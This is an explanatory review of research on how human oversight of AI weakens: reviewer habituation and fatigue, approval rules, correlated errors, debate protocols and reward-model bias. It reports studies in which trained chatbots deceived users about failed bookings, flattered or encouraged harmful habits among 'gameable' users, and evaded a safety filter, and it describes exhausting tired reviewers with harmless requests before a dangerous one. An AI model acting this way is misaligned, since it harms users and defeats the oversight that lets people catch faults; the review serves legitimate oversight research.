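Habituation is the decline in scrutiny that follows many uneventful approvals. It differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which a reviewer can show on the first day. Because habituation develops with experience, researchers have to follow the same people over time to find it.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how people's reviewing changes over time, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together. When a coding agent writes a change, it submits a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the project, and a person reviews it. For 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests, Yu and colleagues compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The records covered 11,429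 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early reviews to 36.8% in the late ones. When Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into tenths by experience, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. This increase is larger because it leaves out the middle of the record. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

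Reviewers may have approved more because the code got better. Developers updated all four main agents during 2025, and reviewers should approve more code when it improves. Yu and colleagues found that the typical pull request did not get smaller, so the reviewers were probably not just receiving easier work. They also fitted a separate model to each reviewer and found that approvals rose with the number of reviews the person had done rather than with the date. But a person's review count and the date rise together, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so these models have little data to separate the two effects.

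Yu and colleagues also collected reviews of code that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' requests and 37.8% of those from people. By June, the approval rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the agents' rate, so the reviewers had evidently not become more lenient about everything. But an improvement in the agents' code would have produced the same divergence, so the comparison does not help to decide between improvement and habituation.

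Yu and colleagues' best evidence for habituation is the drop in comments, which was largest among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But comments are an imperfect measure of inspection, because better code gives a careful reader less to comment on. The median time between a request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The researchers attribute this mainly to growing backlogs, but they had no record of how long anyone spent reading.

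They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so nobody can tell from these records whether false approvals increased. In Anthropic's test, people caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. This is better evidence of declining scrutiny, because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous.

Of the 400 reviewers in the GitHub records, 52 never approved a request and five approved every one. If everybody had approved a third of requests at random, at most about seven people would have approved none, and almost certainly nobody would have approved all. The 52 may not have been strict, since a GitHub reviewer can comment without giving a verdict and leave the approval to somebody else. The five are more worrying, because they approved any faulty code they received.

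### Checking without finding the fault

A reviewer can appear busy and still miss a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. Two of the six solutions were correct, two contained a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and two contained a silent fault that the tests did not detect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have produced a balance other than zero.

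Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results, although in 65 of the 71 they did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests. In 23 cases, these checks were general, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. When they missed a silent fault, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. Their typing speed, cursor movement and heart rate did not distinguish the faults they fixed from those they missed either.

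Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairs. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also useful, provided the researchers compared only ratings from the same person. The sixteen people who caught one silent fault and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. A designer could ask reviewers the same question, but the answers would probably become less honest if pay depended on them.

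Participants fixed more silent faults late in the session, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. The share they fixed rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, though practice may explain some of this improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because the second group included only six people and some faults were much harder to find than others.

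### Asking a tiring reviewer about less

If each request uses up some attention, asking a person to approve everything could be less safe than asking about only the riskier actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for a coding agent. A filter gives each of the agent's proposed actions a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones go ahead and sends the rest to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is:

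*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and *C* is the number they can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each request, to 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

When this reviewer had to judge all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best setting sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, the best setting sent the reviewer 72% of the actions and reduced the share of dangerous actions getting through from 39% to 22%.

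Turan assumed a fatigue curve and did not measure fatigue in people. He says the result follows directly from that curve, and that a study of real reviewers would have to establish its true shape. He also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which makes the figures optimistic. His formula has no term for rest, although Mackworth's volunteers recovered after a break. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, whereas most real requests are harmless.

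Sending the reviewer fewer actions also helps only if the filter can tell which ones are likely to be harmless. Even the most tired reviewer in this model catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, so if the filter chose actions at random, sending everything for review would still be the safest policy.

The simulation also suggests that someone could exploit a tiring reviewer by using up their attention on harmless requests before sending a dangerous one. At a capacity of 25, a dangerous action that followed 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time when the filter sent 88% of routine actions for review. When the filter sent only 26%, the reviewer was still fresh at that point, and no dangerous action got through until the agent had proposed about 100 harmless ones.

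### When many raters tire together

A pool of raters can make up for one person's lapses if others are alert at the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what would happen if working conditions affected many raters in the same way. They define a rater's state as the person's mood, attention and ability to regulate emotions while working. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

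Suppose raters make a share *f* of their judgements under strain, and strain raises their chance of preferring the comforting answer by *δ*. Across all judgements, that chance rises by an average of *f* × *δ*. If *f* is 20% and *δ* is 15 percentage points, the comforting answer's chance of winning an evenly matched comparison rises from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its reward is then higher than the other answer's by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

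Training can magnify this small lead. In an idealised version of RLHF, the odds of the model giving the comforting answer rather than the other one are multiplied by exp(0.12/*λ*), where *λ* is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If *λ* is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove the bias, because the errors lean in one direction. Separately, correlation between raters makes their ratings less informative than the same number of independent ratings. *N* raters in groups of *n*, with a correlation of *ρ* within each group, provide as much information as *N*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent raters. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation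 among RLHF raters.

The whole hypothesis is untested. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderators and people who label harmful material, and it does not show that strain changes how raters compare answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the more distressing material raters have seen, the more they will favour validating answers. Testing this requires records of individual raters' work that companies keep private. Stable ratings over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

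### Tired approvals as training data

Reviewers' approvals can also affect how a model behaves later, if developers use them for training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a possible feedback loop. An alert reviewer may question an agent's plan, while a tired one may accept it because the explanation reads smoothly. If the developer treats approvals from both as signs of success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such plans give the next reviewer less reason to stop and think, so more easy approvals go into the next round of training.

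The catch rates from Anthropic's test give an idea of how much fatigue could weaken the training signal. If a model lost reward only when someone refused a dangerous command, it would lose reward for about one in six such commands early in a session and about one in twenty later. Training would then discourage equally dangerous commands less than a third as often later in the session.

No one has yet demonstrated the complete loop, and the position paper presents it as a possibility. There is evidence for some of its parts. Refusals dropped during Anthropic's sessions, and users' ratings probably played a role in GPT-4o's sycophancy. The loop also requires developers to trust approvals without checking them. They could instead compare approvals with an independent measure of review quality, such as how many planted errors reviewers caught.

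## How approval rules magnify or contain one weak reviewer

The damage from one careless reviewer depends on how many approvals an output needs and whether the submitter (the person or AI system sending it for review) can choose the reviewer or try again. The earlier example of ten reviewers, nine with a catch rate of 90% and one with 20%, shows how large the differences can be.

Suppose one approval is enough and the developer assigns reviewers at random. A faulty output has a 90% chance of going to a careful reviewer, who approves it 10% of the time, and a 10% chance of going to the weak one, who approves it 80% of the time. Its chance of getting through is:

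0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.09 + 0.08 = 17%

The weak reviewer does a tenth of the reviews but gives 47% of the false approvals (0.08/0.17). If the submitter can choose the reviewer and always picks the weak one, the nine careful reviewers no longer help, and 80% of faulty outputs get through.

### Trying again

A submitter who cannot choose the reviewer may still be able to resubmit a rejected output. A randomly chosen reviewer rejects a faulty output 83% of the time, so three in a row all reject it 57% of the time (0.83³). The other 43% of faulty outputs get through within three attempts, and 84% get through within ten. Resubmitting also works when no reviewer is weak, but it takes more attempts. If all ten reviewers caught 90% of faults, 27% of faulty outputs would get through within three attempts and 65% within ten. These figures assume that each attempt goes to a reviewer picked at random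 from all ten, who doesn't know about the earlier rejections.

Scientific conferences have a similar problem, because authors can resubmit a rejected paper the following year. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models this as a game in which a conference announces its standard and authors decide whether to submit or publish somewhere less prestigious. In the simplest version, authors know how good their papers are, so a rejection teaches them nothing. Anyone who finds it worth submitting once will keep submitting until the paper gets in. The conference therefore rejects many papers each year but eventually accepts every paper submitted, including some below the standard it meant to enforce.

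The conference has to set its official bar above the quality it wants. Zhang and colleagues call the difference the resubmission gap, and find that it grows when reviewers are less accurate, the conference is more prestigious or authors are more patient. An AI agent that can retry in seconds is like a very patient author. The gap doesn't depend on having one weak reviewer, since they model all reviewers as equally error-prone.

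Conferences could limit resubmissions or require authors to attach their old reviews. In the model, these policies mostly save reviewers' time and leave the conference's quality the same or slightly better, though Zhang and colleagues call this part of their analysis preliminary. In the pool of ten, keeping a record of verdicts helps much more. If an output needs two approvals before two rejections, each from a different reviewer, a faulty output gets through only 6.6% of the time.

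Banning all resubmission would block outputs whose faults the submitter has fixed. A developer could instead send a revised output back to the reviewer who rejected the original, since that reviewer at least knows which fault to look for.

### Requiring more than one approval

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares two ways of using a second reviewer. In a "polyarchy", a project that one reviewer rejects gets a second review, and either approval is enough. If each reviewer approves with probability *p*, the project's chance of approval is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*. In a "hierarchy", both reviewers must approve, so the chance is *p*². A faulty output that each reviewer has a 17% chance of approving would be approved 31% of the time in a polyarchy and 3% of the time in a hierarchy. For a sound output that each reviewer has a 90% chance of approving, the rates would be 99% and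 81%. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* reaches the same general result for people of similar ability: polyarchies accept more of the bad projects and hierarchies reject more of the good ones.

A majority of three is a common compromise. When the developer draws three different reviewers at random from the ten, the weak one is among them 30% of the time. A committee of three careful reviewers approves a faulty output if at least two of them miss the fault:

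3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If the weak reviewer is on the committee, the output gets through when both careful reviewers miss the fault, or when one of them misses it and the weak reviewer does too:

0.1² + 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 15.4%

Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives 0.7 × 2.8% + 0.3 × 15.4%, or about 6.6%. Committees that include the weak reviewer still account for 70% of these false approvals. A submitter who could choose the committee would get 15.4% of faulty outputs through, which is bad but far below 80%.

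If all three reviewers must approve, a careful committee passes 0.1³, or 0.1%, of faulty outputs. A committee with the weak reviewer passes 0.1² × 0.8, or 0.8%. The weighted average across committees is about 0.3%.

Stricter rules can also block more good work. Suppose every reviewer, including the weak one, wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs. In practice, a lax reviewer would probably reject fewer, which would slightly lower most of the figures in the last column.

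| Approval rule | Faulty outputs approved | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One random reviewer | 17% | 10% |
| One reviewer chosen by the submitter | 80% | 10% |
| Up to three random attempts, one approval needed | 43% | 0.1% |
| Majority of three different reviewers | 6.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.3% | 27.1% |

A majority of three beats one random reviewer on both kinds of error, at the price of extra reviews. Choosing between a majority and unanimity is harder. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* has a formula for an organisation's expected output that helps with this:

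*Y* = *a* × *x*₁ × *f*₁ − (1 − *a*) × *x*₂ × *f*₂

Here *a* is the share of projects that are good, *x*₁ is the gain from accepting a good one, and *x*₂ is the loss from accepting a bad one. *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the chances of accepting a good project and a bad one. If 2% of an AI system's outputs are faulty, unanimity is better than a majority only when the loss from approving a faulty output is more than about 190 times the gain from approving a sound one. If half the outputs are faulty, the threshold falls to about four times. A developer might therefore reserve unanimity for actions that could do serious damage, or for outputs already marked as suspicious.

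All these figures assume that people read as carefully in a committee as they do alone, but they may not. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that adding backup staff can make a system less reliable, because each person leaves the work to the others. In the pool of ten, the careful reviewers' catch rate would have to fall from 90% to about 79% before a majority vote of three let through more faults than one random reviewer working alone. Requiring unanimous approval leaves more room for slacking, since only 8% of faulty outputs would get past all three reviewers even if the careful reviewers' catch rate fell to 60%.

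In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, going beyond three reviews per paper rarely improved results, while more accurate reviews often improved them substantially.

### Is a pool only as strong as its weakest member?

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian uses a city wall to explain three ways a system's reliability can depend on the people who maintain it. If the wall's strength depends on everyone's combined work, reliability depends on total effort. If attackers can get in at the lowest point, reliability depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, reliability depends on the best shot.

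The effect of one weak reviewer in a pool of ten depends on the approval rule. When the developer assigns each output to one random reviewer, the false approval rate depends on the pool's average catch rate. When submitters can choose their reviewer, it depends on the lowest catch rate in the pool. When three people must all approve, one alert reviewer can stop a faulty output, so spotting faults becomes a best-shot task. But the strictest of the three can also block a sound output alone.

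Hiring more reviewers can therefore weaken oversight. Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they add people with different costs of effort, because reliability depends on the person least willing to make an effort. Review pools have a simpler problem, which is that a larger pool is more likely to include a weak reviewer. If one in ten recruits is weak, a pool of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one, and a pool of fifty has a 99.5% chance. This matters a lot if submitters can find the weak reviewer and send everything to that person, but it hardly matters if submissions are assigned at random, because the average quality of review stays about the same.

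In Varian's total-effort and best-shot models, one person does all the work and the others rely on that person. Developers who require several approvals should probably record each reviewer's verdict before the reviewers see each other's, to tell who is catching faults and who is just agreeing.

### The jury theorem and shared mistakes

The idea that a majority is more reliable than its members goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives a modern version, in which a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above 1/2, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, the majority's chance of being right rises with each larger odd group size and approaches 100%. When each voter is right 90% of the time,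 the majority is right 97.2% of the time with three voters and 99.1% with five.

Condorcet's jury theorem implies that adding independent voters makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is wrong more than half the time. The weak reviewer may be right about most outputs but is wrong about most faulty ones, approving 80% of them. Three such reviewers, voting independently and deciding by majority, would approve about 90%.

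A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but their errors may still not be independent, because they can make the same mistake for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, a shared language or method, and shared conditions such as noise or heat as possible reasons. Reviewers who never meet may still read the same misleading summary that an AI agent wrote of its own work.

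Correlated errors can reduce the benefit of a majority. Suppose the nine careful reviewers all miss the same tenth of faults and catch the rest, while the weak reviewer still approves 80% of every kind. Individual catch rates are unchanged, so one random reviewer still approves 17% of faulty outputs. But any committee of three includes at least two careful reviewers, who always agree, so the majority approves 10% of faulty outputs, compared with 6.6% when errors were independent. Requiring all three to approve lowers the rate only to 9.4%, instead of 0.3%.

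In this case the majority rule entirely removes the weak reviewer's effect, but the careful reviewers still share a weakness. A submitter would gain nothing by looking for the weak reviewer, but could get a majority to approve every output with the kind of fault that the careful reviewers miss.

Adding reviewers doesn't help with such faults. Suppose a tenth of faults are tricky, and careful reviewers have an 82% chance of missing each of those and a 2% chance of missing each of the rest, which again averages 10%. A majority of three careful reviewers would let through about 9.2% of faulty outputs, and a majority of five about 9.6%. As the committee grows, it catches nearly all the ordinary faults but misses nearly all the tricky ones.

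Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that this difficulty is built into the theorem. Across all questions, people are plausibly right most of the time, but their errors are not independent because some questions mislead everyone. Independence is more plausible among questions with the same evidence and the same pitfalls, but people are usually wrong about some of those sets of questions. Later versions of the theorem assume only that people are competent more often than not, in which case a larger group can still be more reliable but never becomes infallible.

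Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors reduce the accuracy of a majority vote among AI judges. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that the nine votes were worth about two independent ones. Ten human labels were worth roughly four to six independent votes across three sets of sentences, though this estimate treats the people as interchangeable. Human committees may therefore gain more from voting than committees of AI models, but much less than the jury theorem predicts.

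### Patent examiners

Patent examiners differ in leniency, and the applicants they review have money at stake. In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, Lemley and Sampat (2012) followed 9,846 applications filed with the US Patent and Trademark Office in January 2001. Among applications in the same technical field, examiners with at least eight years' experience granted patents 11 percentage points more often than those in their first two years. When they granted a patent, they were also 13 points more likely to do so without first rejecting the application.

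Lemley and Sampat tested whether experienced American examiners are better at recognising good inventions by checking how the European Patent Office decided the same applications. Where it had granted a patent, an American examiner's experience made no significant difference. But experienced examiners were more likely than new ones to grant patents that the European office had refused. This suggests that they are more lenient, though Lemley and Sampat are reluctant to treat the European decisions as correct. The experienced examiners also had less time for each application, and senior colleagues no longer checked their work.

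Applicants had little chance to choose a lenient examiner. In interviews, most supervisors said they assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number, which the patent office gives out in order of arrival. A minority gave the oldest waiting application to whoever finished first, which sends more work to fast examiners. Lemley and Sampat found no consistent relation between an examiner's experience and an application's length or the number of countries where the applicant had filed it. This is good evidence that experienced examiners weren't getting easier cases, though a few well-informed applicants could still have found a way to steer their applications.

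Applicants can keep trying, however, even after what the patent office calls a final rejection. They can amend the application, ask to speak to the examiner or file a follow-on application. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) studied drug patents that were later litigated. Relatively few examiners had issued them, and 90% covered minor changes to existing drugs. After an initial rejection, their owners were more likely than owners of other patents in the field to argue rather than amend the application. They evidently thought persistence was worthwhile, but the concentration among a few examiners doesn't show that they had sought those examiners out.

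People can also take advantage of lenient examiners after a patent is granted. Feng and Jaravel (2016), in *Who Feeds the Trolls*, found that companies that buy patents to sue over them, rather than to make products, tended to buy patents granted by examiners who often approved small advances with vaguely worded claims. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the buyers choose among patents that have already been granted. Something similar could happen in a review pool if a developer assigns outputs to reviewers at random but trains a model on everything that passed. In the pool of ten, the weak reviewer would have approved nearly half of the faulty examples in that training set.

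### From weak reviewers to weak questions

An AI system that cannot choose its reviewer may still influence what the reviewer has to judge. If people judge some questions badly, the system could gain as much by raising those questions as by getting a lenient reviewer.

Researchers have studied this problem in AI debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue about whether an output is correct and a person judges. Theoretical versions usually start from a computation that asks a person for a judgement wherever one is needed and would give a safe answer if run in full. Because that computation is too long to run, debate checks only a few of the judgements. The full computation must still be one that would give a safe answer despite the mistakes people make.

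*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes an assumption about human mistakes. Let *μ* (mu) be a distribution of questions, meaning a list of possible questions with the probability that each comes up. The assumption is that a question drawn from *μ* has at most a probability *ε* (epsilon), such as 1%, of being one that people answer wrongly, and that nobody knows which questions those are.

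Irving's protocol guards against the worst possible placement of these errors. Alice, one of the AI debaters, argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose any set of questions that covers no more than *ε* of *μ* and change the human answers to them however he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument would also survive people's real mistakes, because Bob could have chosen exactly the questions they get wrong. Irving gives this result for debaters with unlimited computing power and is less sure what happens when their computing power is limited.

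Listing every question whose answer Bob wants to change would be impossible in practice. Irving suggests making a frozen copy of Bob at the start and asking it, for each question, whether Bob would replace the answer. The developer could test the copy on a sample of questions from *μ* to check that it doesn't replace answers too often. The copy would have to work out a lot in advance, which Irving thinks could be very hard.

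#### Which questions does ε refer to?

A value for *ε* means little until someone specifies *μ*. It could cover the questions people normally face or the questions that trained debaters put to them, and these could be very different.

Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions in their ordinary work. If half the questions in a debate come from that 1%, people will be wrong about half the time. Training could cause this shift without anyone planning it. If it rewards winning, debaters will more often raise questions that people get wrong in their favour. The pool of ten reviewers is vulnerable in the same way, because its average false approval rate is 17% only while reviewers are assigned at random.

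If no question comes up more than *c* times as often in debates as in ordinary work, the error rate in debates is at most *c* × *ε*, where *ε* is the error rate in ordinary work. With an *ε* of 1%, the error rate in debates could be up to 10% when *c* is 10, and when *c* is 100 the limit is 100%, which gives no protection. A developer who wanted to rely on the ordinary error rate would therefore have to restrict how far training can change the mix of questions.

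Developers could instead define *ε* on the questions that the debaters ask. Irving points out that developers can always identify these questions by observing the trained systems, whereas they may not know what people's normal questions look like. But they would still have to assume a low error rate on the debaters' questions, and further training could change those questions again.

#### Can anyone measure ε?

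In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check *ε* by experiment when many important questions have no known answer to compare with people's judgements. Irving replied that more resources, such as a team with more expertise and time, can sometimes produce better answers. Comparing ordinary judgements with those answers would give some idea of *ε*, provided the developer knew *μ*. This works only to the extent that the team doesn't share the original reviewers' mistakes.

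Irving's other suggestion was for developers to set *ε* by raising it until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lowering it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It would find the largest error rate the protocol can guard against while remaining useful, but people's real error rate could be higher.

Dai also worried that few arguments could survive Bob's changes, but made the point with an analogy from computer science and wasn't sure how relevant it was. An important subject may make up only a tiny fraction of *μ*. If questions about one kind of safety failure are 0.5% of all questions and *ε* is 1%, Bob can replace every human answer on the subject, and Alice cannot win any argument that depends on those answers. This suggests that *μ* should be narrow enough for the subject under debate to make up a large part of it.

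Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that human error is too complicated for one number. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or unwell, and their skills differ. Some mistakes are close to random, but those that come from manipulation can all point in the same direction. A single *ε* can cover both kinds, since it allows for errors where they do the most harm. But a developer who measured it with rested experts would underestimate it for tired reviewers.

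Recent theoretical work also depends on assumptions about human judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a debate protocol for sufficiently stable problems and proves that no protocol can do better without further assumptions about the structure of human judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents an approach that needs only one AI system to argue its case, provided that the underlying computation is robust. It suggests that redundancy could make many tasks robust, but leaves open how to formalize this idea.

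*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human error, whereas many formal guarantees treat people's judgements as correct by definition. It assumes limits on how often a check passes a false claim and on how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Whoever uses the protocol has to supply both numbers, and an error rate measured on the pool's most careful reviewer would be too low for a check done by the weakest.

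## Whether a model can tell which raters are easy to please

Suppose a developer asks raters to choose between a frank answer and a flattering one. A tenth of the raters choose the flattering answer 95% of the time, and the rest choose it 20% of the time. Across the whole pool, raters choose it 27.5% of the time:

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.275

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the flattering answer's reward is then about 0.97 lower than the frank answer's, because ln(0.275/0.725) is about −0.97. Training on these choices discourages flattery, even though a tenth of the raters nearly always choose the flattering answer.

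Suppose that something in the prompt shows when one of those raters is judging. The reward model can then learn different values for those prompts, where the flattering answer leads by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. On all other prompts, it trails by about 1.4. A model trained on these rewards would learn to flatter the tenth and be frank with everyone else, even though the raters' choices are the same as before. Averaging therefore protects against a gullible minority only when nothing in the prompt identifies them.

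Most cues are imperfect. In this example, flattery wins more often than it loses once easily pleased raters make up over 40% of the people who show the cue. Easily pleased raters are 10% of the pool, so the cue has to be more than six times as common among them as among other raters. If they were 2% of the pool, it would have to be about 33 times as common. A smaller minority is harder to exploit because a model needs a more distinctive cue to identify it.

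The second premise of the weak-link argument is that such cues exist and that training can pick them up.

### Training a chatbot on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests this most directly. It calls a user "gameable" if a chatbot can win their approval by harmful means, and examines whether training teaches a chatbot to treat gameable users differently.

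Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations for it to answer, and a language model playing the user rated each reply from one to ten. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the Llama model on both groups, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

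There were four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit or urge and wanted encouragement. In the second, users asked an assistant to make a booking, but the booking tool always failed and the users could not see the error. In the third, users asked for advice on whether to try something risky. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

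When every user was gameable, harmful behaviour developed within a few rounds of training in all four settings. The therapy chatbot encouraged the habits users were struggling with. The booking assistant falsely told users that their booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of booking. The advice chatbot left out risks, and the political one agreed with users however extreme their views. Before training, the model had rarely behaved badly outside the advice and political settings, and training could reinforce only replies the chatbot happened to produce.

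Williams and colleagues then made only a minority of the therapy users gameable. Each conversation began with stored notes about the user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Making the gameable group smaller did little to weaken the effect. This result applies only to the therapy setting, where the notes almost perfectly indicated which users were gameable.

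### Favourite colours and other cues

Giving the chatbot a note that a user is gullible comes very close to telling it whom to exploit, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues. In these tests, half of the users were gameable.

In one version, the notes distinguished gameable users from the others only by favourite colour, mentioning red things the gameable users owned or liked and blue things for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that a model may be especially careful with someone described as gullible, and so take longer to learn that harmful replies are rewarded. A model can therefore learn to use a cue that has no sensible connection with leniency, as long as the two are correlated in the training data.

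Another version had no notes, and the two groups' opening messages were hard to tell apart. The chatbot had difficulty distinguishing the groups after one message but did so easily when the conversation continued for a second turn.

The hardest version gave both groups identical opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how the user responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. These rates would probably not last if gameable users were rare. If 2% of users were gameable, the same rates would mean that about 93% of the harmful conversations were with people who disliked them, and training would discourage the behaviour. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to depend on how common gameable users are.

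Training on user feedback increased harmful behaviour in larger models too. Williams and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model, but they did not repeat the test with 2% of users. All of these models are small and old by the standards of 2026. A more capable model would probably recognise a cue more easily, though better safety training might make it less likely to act on one.

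Williams and colleagues also looked for signs that the chatbot was planning to exploit people. They asked a version trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasons before replying to the same fictional person with two different sets of character traits. It gave harmful advice for one set and sound advice for the other, and nearly always described both as good for the user. Sometimes it wrote that it should deceive the person for their own benefit, and in rare cases it gave a harmful motive without claiming that the person would benefit. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

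### Safety tests, safety data and filters

Standard safety tests mostly missed the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of the therapy users had been gameable, the scores did not differ at all.

A model that behaves badly only in response to a particular cue will pass a test that doesn't include the cue. Testing on realistic therapy conversations would help, but if the tester drew users at random and the chatbot harmed only the gameable 2%, at least 98% of the results would look fine. A developer would have to compare the model's behaviour across groups of users, and the favourite-colour experiment shows how hard it could be to guess which groups to compare.

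Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by adding standard safety examples to every round of training. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but did little in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data. The safety examples also improved the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

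The researchers had more success with a filter. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. They tried versions with general instructions, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best.

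In the booking setting, filtering made the problem harder to see. Instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, the assistant learned to steer users away from booking. The filter let many of these conversations through, although its instructions stated that users could not see the error and listed hiding it as an example of deception.

The filter failed differently in the therapy and political settings. It removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. The remaining conversations were borderline, but they were evidently enough for the chatbot to learn what users wanted and take it further. Besides checking that each training example is acceptable, developers may therefore need to check whether the acceptable examples that users liked best lean towards something unacceptable.

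### Would real users reward this?

No real person took part in these experiments, and parts of them are plainly artificial, since booking tools failed every time and risky choices reliably turned out well for users in the advice setting. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that their findings matter as long as a small share of real people sometimes reward harmful replies, which is easy to believe.

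Their argument is less convincing about how easily a model could find those people. The simulated gameable users rewarded harmful replies fairly consistently, but real ones might do so only sometimes. Suppose the easily pleased raters in the opening example chose flattery 60% of the time instead of 95%. For flattery to increase the model's reward, a cue would then have to be 27 times as common among them as among other raters, instead of six times. Real feedback is also sparse. Williams and colleagues had a rating for every reply and could select the most extreme ones, while most users of a commercial chatbot never rate anything.

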